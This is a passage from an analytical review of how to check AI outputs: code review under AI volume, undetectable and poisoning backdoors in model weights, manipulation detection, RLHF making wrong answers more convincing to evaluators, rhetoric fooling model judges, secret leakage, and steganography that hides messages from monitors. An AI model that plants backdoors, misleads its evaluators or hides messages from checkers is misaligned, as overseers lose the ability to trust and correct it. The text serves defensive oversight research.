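People still make many of the final decisions about code, but AI now writes it faster than they can read it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that wanted to double the number of code changes each developer completed. They analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new changes.

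The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If these figures share a baseline, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled.

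The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers had twice as many changes to read, so most approvals without comment are unlikely to have followed a careful reading, though some may have.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. It is even weaker evidence about backdoors, since developers have no reason to reverse a change that appears to work.

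People and models may also check less when they trust the producer too much. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked the figures in drafts written for a client. Reviewers who believed that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no wrong figures through. A programming model that is usually right could also lead reviewers to check its code less, though the experiment didn't test code review.

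AI tools also add to reviewers' work when they report flaws. *26th May 2026* (2026), a post on Simon Willison's blog, quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, or more than one a day. Their quality was "way higher than ever before", so his team couldn't dismiss them. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to recover. In October they began handling less serious reports in public, partly in the hope that others would help assess them.

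If confirming a report takes two hours, 45 reports take more than two working weeks. Oversight plans that rely on AI critics therefore need enough people, or reliable enough automatic tests, to check the critics' reports.

### Backdoors in a model's weights

Some backdoors in trained models are provably undetectable if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The model does well on the bank's own test cases, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

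Write h for an honestly trained model that labels each input +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a key. For any input x, whoever has the key can quickly compute a very similar input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first applies to any model but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless an input carries a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would be as hard as forging a signature, so ordinary testing has practically no chance of finding the backdoor.

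The second result holds even if the bank can see the model's weights, its training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers only certain simple models, in which random numbers determine part of the network. The company chooses numbers that only look random, and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

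This result depends on nobody expecting a reason for each number in a network's weights. In most ordinary source code, a reviewer can ask what each line is for, and an unexplained signature check in a login program would look suspicious. The theorem therefore doesn't show that source code can contain backdoors that no reader could find. But the difference between weights and source code is smaller when a program includes large blocks of data that people can't read, like the test files in XZ.

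The bank could defend itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them properly. This works if the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also depends on the company's expertise to design the training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a common kind of attack can't achieve this level of secrecy. In that attack, the rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training succeeds, the procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A defender can therefore recover any rule that an attacker can plant this way, but needs examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to collect. The result doesn't cover Goldwasser and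 colleagues' backdoors, which enter through the random numbers or through direct changes to the model.

Models can sometimes find less sophisticated backdoors in weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model checked one-page summaries of how further training had changed another model's weights. Some of these updates made the model replace one web address with another. The checker flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and only 7 of 320 clean ones. When its instructions said that the replacement was intended, it flagged one of the 47. This was reasonable, since the same change can be a feature or a backdoor depending on what the owner wants, but it makes the checker depend entirely on whoever writes its instructions.

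### Can repeated searches show that code is clean?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the optimistic case for AI bug-finders, arguing that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with another Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, while defenders had to cover the whole program. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, this advantage shrinks.

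The first part of this argument is strong. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders fix it, and repeating a search helps when luck determines what it finds. For example, Lily caught the backdoor in releases of one image library in only about 39% of runs. If the runs were independent, at least one of five would catch it about 92% of the time.

Finding every flaw is a different matter, as is knowing that none are left. Curl's recent history gives reason for doubt. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, thought that most of the easy fixes were done and saw "a diminishing return" after his team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools and confirmed about 15% as problems. A Mythos scan in May 2026 seemed to support this. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted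 one and rated it as minor.

In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the next release would fix 22 more vulnerabilities. The team rated one of them high severity, only the third to get that rating since 2021. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May, so the Mythos scan didn't necessarily miss them. In November another AI scan reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

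A fall in new reports may not mean that few flaws remain, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 90 of them of a familiar kind. Each search finds half of the remaining familiar flaws and none of the other ten. After seven searches, probably no more than one of the 90 is left, so new reports have almost stopped, but the other ten are all still there. Running the same model again won't find them, though a different model or method might.

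Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can discover but Mythos can't. This is encouraging, but it compares the model with human experts, who miss things too. The finding also concerns accidental flaws, and a clean scan is weaker evidence against sabotage.

The number of flaws can also grow as the code changes. Curl's developers merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks in the autumn of 2026, and any change can introduce a new flaw. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve. A team can reduce this risk through conservative checking, by refusing changes that its reviewers can't follow even when the code seems to work. This would slow development but leave a saboteur fewer places to hide a flaw.

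## Checking for manipulative persuasion

Someone who knows the trigger for a backdoor can run the code to confirm whether the backdoor exists, but no similar test shows whether a text is manipulative. People disagree about what counts as manipulation, and a text's effect depends on who reads it.

Suppose a supplement company's chatbot tells a tired customer, "Three studies found that this supplement improves sleep. Stock is running out, so order tonight." A checker could ask three questions about this message.

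- Are the statements false? This is ordinary fact-checking. The checker has to look up the studies and the stock level.
- Does the text use a recognisable manipulative technique? This is text classification. A classifier with a list of techniques could flag the pressure to order tonight.
- Will the message change this customer's beliefs by illegitimate means? The answer depends on what the customer already knows and whether they realise that the chatbot works for the seller. A pharmacist might read the same message and be unmoved.

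### An argument made only of true facts

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define rational persuasion as influence that has an open goal and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider this harmful in itself, even if it fails, and call it process harm. Outcome harm occurs if the person then changes a belief or action against their own interests. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so a checker can't tell from the text alone whether a message breaks that rule.

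Now suppose the chatbot leaves out the line about stock. Of ten sound studies of the supplement, three found that it improved sleep and seven found no effect. The chatbot describes the three accurately and never mentions the seven. A fact-checker will pass every sentence, and a classifier that looks for urgency, guilt or fear will find nothing.

Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), manipulation critically involves pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user has no reason to suspect. The chatbot would then be manipulating a customer who thinks it is a neutral adviser, but not one who knows it is a salesperson. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, which could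 cover even an open sales pitch. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, the answer depends largely on whether leaving out seven studies misrepresents the evidence, as it surely does if the customer takes the three to be typical.

A checker that had the seven missing studies could catch the omission by pointing to any one of them. But to confirm that nothing important is missing, it would have to rule out every important omission. Since every reply leaves something out, the checker also needs a standard for what the reader ought to be told.

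Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments that come close to this case. They had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India learn about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. Others talked to a version instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. A control group read one-sided information cards.

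In the policy conversations, 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, compared with 30.3% from the model told to use them. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition, and both were more effective than the cards. A classifier that looked for the cues would have passed more than nine in ten replies from the model with only a covert goal. Checking for the cues still has some use, because they made a difference on some measures in finance and health.

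### How AI changes political views

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured effects on readers directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

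Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. A model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the older of the two when a reward model picked the most promising of 12 possible replies at each turn. Monitors therefore shouldn't be designed on the assumption that a small producer is a weak persuader.

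Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar method to compare newer models with human persuaders. These included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
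| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

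The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. A cap on message length might therefore reduce a chatbot's influence without anyone having to judge what it writes. But the limited AI was still persuasive, and the cap would also shorten honest explanations.

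### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The settings that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to provide facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

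However, the false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Fact-checking could therefore make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

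People can't be relied on to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the model.

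### Detecting manipulation in labelled dialogues

A classifier needs examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree about what counts as manipulative. Wang and colleagues had students label 4,000 film dialogues as manipulative or not, with three students for each. Their agreement was 0.596, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues, or 73%. The other 27% were split two to one, so one student changing their mind could have reversed the majority label. A checker that disagrees with one of these labels may therefore be right, which makes any score based on them a limited measure of its accuracy.

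GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, did poorly even on the dialogues that all three students agreed about. It judged 65.7% correctly, or 72.4% after seeing three examples. Flagging everything would have scored 69%, because that was the share of manipulative dialogues. The model also flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues and tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation.

Wang and colleagues had selected these film dialogues because they were likely to be manipulative, and 79% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags in this test were correct. When the model searched the whole collection of scripts, the researchers agreed with only 464 of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they examined, or 34%. Manipulation is less common in unselected dialogue, so a monitor that reads mostly ordinary conversations would also have a smaller share of correct flags.

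Later studies found similar limits. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) required trained candidates to match at least 85 of 100 labels before they could work as annotators, even though the test used only dialogues from Wang and colleagues' dataset on which the original annotators had all agreed. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which used conversations among several people, agreement between annotators was only 0.429. Anger and shaming were fairly easy to label, but denial and feigned innocence were hard. A transcript may not show whether innocence is feigned, because that depends on what the speaker knows.

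Models can now agree with people nearly as much as people agree with one another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had a model label messages from real chats. Agreement was 0.613 among three people and 0.566 between the model and their majority. The model's reliability varied by label, though. Reviewers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as showing a user's suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as showing violent thoughts. Where people already disagree about a label, a better model won't help much unless the label is defined more clearly.

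### Does a manipulative text change the reader's mind?

Shen and colleagues tested whether manipulation detectors can predict an effect on the reader. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or selling something. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

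The researchers then scored every conversation with detection methods from four earlier studies. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The detectors may still have identified the techniques correctly, since a manipulative message can be less effective than a subtle one.

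Four models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the person's new rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. But even the best predictions were off by about 14 points on average. Always predicting "no change" would have been off by about 16 points, the average amount that beliefs moved in either direction. Only one model improved much when given the person's demographic details and personality scores.

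Simulated readers can give a misleading impression of how well detection works. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Models' manipulation scores correlated at −0.89 with how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. This is weaker evidence that detected techniques do harm than it appears, because the correlation was calculated from averages over 200 dialogues at a time, which hide individual differences, and GPT-4o was also the judge. The judge could also read the models' private reasoning, which a monitor may not be able to see.

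Even a perfect prediction of belief change would not show whether the chatbot used illegitimate means, because good arguments change minds too. A checker would also have to work out whether the customer would still want the supplement after learning about the seven other studies and who runs the chatbot.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Persuasion differs from the other harms because a persuasive text may also convince the person checking it, whereas a code backdoor has no effect on the person reading the code.

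Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people, or a reward model that imitates them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for questions about passages, using a reward model trained on general human preferences, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

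The trained models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with selected quotations or more believable invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The evaluators used the full three minutes for passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they had not become careless.

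A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that the training set-up caused much of this. It says the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only answers that sounded right, and the model in training usually saw too short an extract to work out the answer. When the critics gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though rewards and accuracy still did not move in opposite directions. They tested only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

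In *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. But overseers often lack the evidence they need to judge an answer, and the experiment shows what a producer can learn in that situation.

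### Model judges and rhetoric

Persuasion also works on model judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six sets of mathematics problems. The wording should not have affected the scores, because it did not change whether a solution was correct. Yet all 14 model judges were susceptible and often gave these solutions inflated scores. Some changes to the judges' instructions helped, but a substantial effect remained.

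It is harder to tell whether rhetoric has misled a judge when nobody knows the right answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models as judges of difficult legal questions, which have no agreed answer to test a ruling against. A judge that changes its ruling after reading a strong argument may be right to do so. The study therefore tries to separate the effect of an argument's legal content from the effect of its style.

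Developers can probably still protect a model judge better than a human one. They can keep it out of the conversation, so the producer can't adapt to its reactions. They can run it many times, starting afresh each time. They can have another model restate the argument in neutral language, so the judge never sees the original.

The mathematics judges only read finished solutions and were still susceptible to persuasion, so keeping the judge out of the conversation isn't enough. Restarting the judge for each case prevents one bad argument from affecting later cases, but a text that fools the judge once will probably fool it again.

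Running the judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote removes random errors but not a consistent bias, so it helps only if the judge is usually right on a single run. Suppose a persuasive but wrong argument has a 60% chance of convincing the judge on each run. A majority vote over 101 independent runs would accept the argument about 98% of the time. If the chance were 40%, the vote would accept it only about 2% of the time.

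Neutral restatement is more promising where the rhetoric is separate from the substance. Removing confident language from a wrong proof leaves the wrong step visible. But much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from the number of claims it makes, and a faithful restatement would keep those claims. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, appeals to fear and guilt, which a restatement would remove, were associated with less belief change. A restatement of the supplement message would still mention only three studies. The judge needs someone to find the other seven, and an opposing model in a debate would have an incentive to do so.

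### Effects that appear only across many conversations

Some persuasion can't be detected in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about an election between two candidates, and each answer mentions one true weakness of one candidate. Each answer looks unremarkable on its own, but 600 of them criticise the same candidate. If the chatbot chose which candidate to criticise at random, with equal odds, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a billion times. One candidate may really have more weaknesses, so the split doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to examine the answers more closely.

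Effects on readers are also hard to detect in any one person. In Shen and colleagues' data, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so nobody could attribute a two-point change in one person to the chatbot. A developer would need about 1,900 people in each of two randomly assigned groups to reliably detect an average effect of two points. Yet an effect of that size on millions of voters could decide a close election.

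The effect of a single conversation fades considerably. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI's long-term influence may therefore depend heavily on how often people talk to it, which a one-off experiment doesn't measure.

Controlled trials can measure how much a system influences people on average, which a monitor can't work out from individual messages. The trials have to cover each important use, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results in finance, health and policy did not predict one another, and that results in India mostly differed from those in the UK and the US. Researchers also can't ethically expose participants to serious harm, which limits what the trials can test.

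The control group determines what a trial can show. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the control group read one-sided cards, so the comparison showed whether talking to the model had more effect than reading one-sided text. To test for selective use of facts, researchers could give the control group a balanced summary instead. If people who asked the chatbot about the supplement ended up much keener on it than people who read about all ten studies, the company would have evidence of a problem even if every sentence the chatbot wrote was true.

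## Checking for data leakage

Some leaks are easier to catch than any of the other harms, while others may be impossible to detect from the text alone. A program can find a leaked password by searching the output for it, but there may be no practical way to distinguish a letter with a hidden message from an ordinary one. The difficulty depends mostly on what the checker has to know besides the output.

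### Known secrets and exact copies

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a 32-character access key and wants to be sure that the agent never writes it in a message. The checker needs the key, or a fingerprint computed from it, and a few lines of code to compare it with every run of 32 characters in the output. "The key appears nowhere in this message" is a universal claim, but it is easy to check because a message contains few runs of 32 characters.

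A search for a list of secrets finds every exact copy and nothing else. A long random key almost never turns up by chance, but short secrets cause more false alarms. A random four-digit number matches a given PIN one time in 10,000, so a monitor that reads a million such numbers a day would raise about 100 false alarms.

### Personal data in recognisable formats

A company can't list every secret in advance, because a customer may type a card number for the first time in the same conversation where it leaks. The checker therefore has to recognize such data by its format. Email addresses have a distinctive structure, so a simple pattern will find most of them. But a 16-digit number could be a card number or an order number. Card numbers include a check digit, but one random number in ten also has a valid one, so the checker has to use the surrounding words too.

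Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small model, with 141 million parameters, to find 12 types of personally identifiable information (PII), such as passport and bank account numbers. They set it to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type. At that setting, it caught 99.9% of email addresses, 97.6% of card numbers and 85.4% of tax numbers on AI4Privacy, a benchmark in eight languages. A model more than twice the size raised average recall by less than one percentage point. Because false alarms can add up across types, a filter that looked for all 12 could still wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

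These recall figures depend heavily on what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel both the training data and the benchmark using their own definitions. The detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 92.3% under the new labels but 23.7% under the benchmark's original ones. The original labels counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Two other AI models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones about 70% of the time, so the true recall probably lies between the two figures. Even on identifiers that both sets of labels accepted, recall varied by language, with at least 97% in six European languages but only 65–77% in Hindi and Telugu.

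Detectors do much worse on a longer list of data types. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. The most sensitive group included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. The F1 score in the table combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 score | Recall on the most sensitive data |
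|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which relies largely on rules | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small model | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, a small model | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

The gap is partly due to what the small detectors were built to find. The Privacy Filter has only eight broad categories, which Vats and colleagues had to match to their 51. *PIIBench* (2026) found the same problem in eight published detectors. Each covered only a small fraction of the 48 types tested, so none reached an F1 score of 0.14 across all of them. But the large models were also better at recognising incomplete data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", while Presidio found 2%.

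A small program is therefore enough to check for a short list of well-defined formats. Facts about someone's religion or health have no fixed format, and even the large models missed about a quarter of the most sensitive mentions.

### Paraphrase and inference

Suppose a firm secretly plans to buy its rival in March, and its agent tells a supplier, "Expect our orders to double in the spring." A search for keys or identifiers would find nothing in this message, so the checker needs to know about the plan and judge what the supplier could infer. This resembles grounded checking, where small models did well on plainly worded claims but badly on claims that needed several steps of reasoning.

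Facts that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a message mentions a 41-year-old woman with a certain disease in a town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 80 is 41 and half of those are women, the town has about 125 women of that age. If the disease affects one person in 5,000, the expected number of patients among them is 0.025, so a second one is very unlikely. To notice this, the checker needs population figures that aren't in the message. It may also need to account for what the reader has learned from earlier messages.

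### When the recipient makes the difference

The same sentence can be a proper disclosure to one person and a leak to another. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information is shared.

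A checker that reads only an AI's output can't always tell whether it leaks private data. Suppose a doctor's AI assistant writes, "Maria takes medication for epilepsy." Sending this sentence to a pharmacist in confidence to fill a prescription is proper, but sending it to Maria's employer without her knowledge is not. Telling her employer would be proper if Maria had asked the doctor to do so in order to change duties.

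A small program can check for data leakage if someone has written down who may read each record and for what purpose. Without such rules, the checker has to judge social norms, which people may disagree about.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) describes a 2024 test, PrivacyLens, in which the leading models of the time leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. Models often behaved differently when they carried out a task than when they answered questions about it. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 study of the same gap between models' judgements and their actions. If models are better at recognising inappropriate disclosures than at avoiding them, asking the same model to check a message before it is sent could prevent some leaks.

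A monitor also has to check an agent's actions, not just its messages. *PrivacyFlow* cites SPILLage, a 2026 study in which agents on live shopping sites revealed unnecessary information through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text. A monitor that read only the text would have seen about one in six of these disclosures. An agent can avoid all of them by doing nothing, so tests also need to measure whether it does its job. In CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark that *PrivacyFlow* also describes, an agent in a simulated office has to pass on the essential entries it finds and withhold the sensitive ones.

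### Comparing two runs

Noninterference is a much stricter standard, under which an output must not vary with the secret at all. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains it as a rule that nothing one part of a system does can influence what another part later sees. For a program f that receives a request x and has access to a secret s, the rule is

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every request x and every two secrets s and s′.

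Suppose an assistant can read a confidential personnel file, and a colleague asks it whether to book Dana on a training course in May. In the first run, the file says Dana will lose her job in April, and the assistant advises waiting. In the second run, the only change is that the file says Dana is staying, and the assistant advises booking. Neither answer mentions the file, but comparing them shows that the advice depends on it.

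Now suppose a different assistant advises waiting in both runs, perhaps because the course is expensive. Its first answer matches the other assistant's word for word but reveals nothing about Dana's job. No checker that sees only that answer can tell which assistant wrote it.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on a system's whole set of possible runs. A checker can test a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" on each run separately, but noninterference concerns how runs relate to one another. Two runs are enough to prove a violation, but proving by testing that there is none requires running every request with every secret. With 1,000 requests and 10,000 possible secrets, that takes ten million runs.

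Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers may differ only by chance. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which applies the same idea to benchmark results, notes that a violation must then be shown statistically. *PACE* (2026) allows AI agents a small tolerance, δ. If two situations differ only in the secret, no observer should be able to tell the outputs apart by more than δ. If the assistant advises waiting 60% of the time with one file and 40% with the other, about 100 runs with each file would usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 51% and 49%, it takes about 10,000 runs with each file.

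A check for leakage has to consider how likely each output is, as well as which outputs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. But if the three options are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three.

Language models have leaked information in this way in experiments. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were given a secret word, told not to reveal it, and asked to write stories. The word never appeared in any story, so a search for it would have found nothing. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Writers with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, but for writers with 12 billion or more, the second model picked correctly 83–84% of the time. More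 capable producers may therefore be harder to check for this kind of leak.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that after a model correctly refused to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs still carried some information about the secret. An adversary trained to recover such secrets obtained full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that refusals and output filters are not enough to protect them.

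### Messages hidden in ordinary text

The writers in these experiments leaked information unintentionally. A producer that leaks deliberately can use steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that this can be done so that no polynomial-time test can tell the result from an ordinary message noticeably better than by guessing.

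The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that the sender can draw samples of ordinary messages. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Hopper and colleagues later showed that both conditions are also necessary. Language models make the second condition easier to meet because they produce text by sampling.

Under these assumptions, a larger checker won't help if it sees only the text. Like the theorems about jailbreak filters, the result shows that undetectable outputs can exist, not that any model has learned to produce them. The sender also needs a partner who knows how to read the message. A hidden message can't carry more information than the randomness in the text allows, so limiting the volume of text limits how much a sender can hide in it.

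### Restricting access and tracking information

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what a producer can reveal, most simply by withholding the secret from it. A scheduling assistant that receives only free and busy times can't reveal the names of the people its owner is meeting, but it also can't remind the owner who they are.

When a task needs the secret, information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, can label each item with the people who may read it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read a budget, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a staffing plan. Anything a model writes after reading both gets the label

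{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

Before the agent sends an email, a small program checks that every recipient is on this list. The program doesn't read the email, so it works the same whether the text copies the budget, paraphrases it or hides it. This conservative checking would also block harmless emails, such as one to Ann about lunch.

Developers can reduce such needless blocking by keeping sensitive or untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, does this:

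1. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as Bob's email address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every use of a tool.

An attacker who plants instructions in a message might cause the second model to extract the wrong address, but can't change the plan. The policy can also block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, their tool returns that path, which the first model can use to repair the plan.

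Neither system fully achieves noninterference. Costa and colleagues say enforcing it would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after an agent reads something secret. FIDES blocks direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If an agent books a taxi only when a private diary shows a hospital appointment, the booking reveals that there is one. FIDES can reduce some of these leaks by restricting what the planning model learns to a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports gaps in CaMeL's defences. The policy will also allow a leak if someone labels a file with the wrong readers.

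### What information-flow control costs

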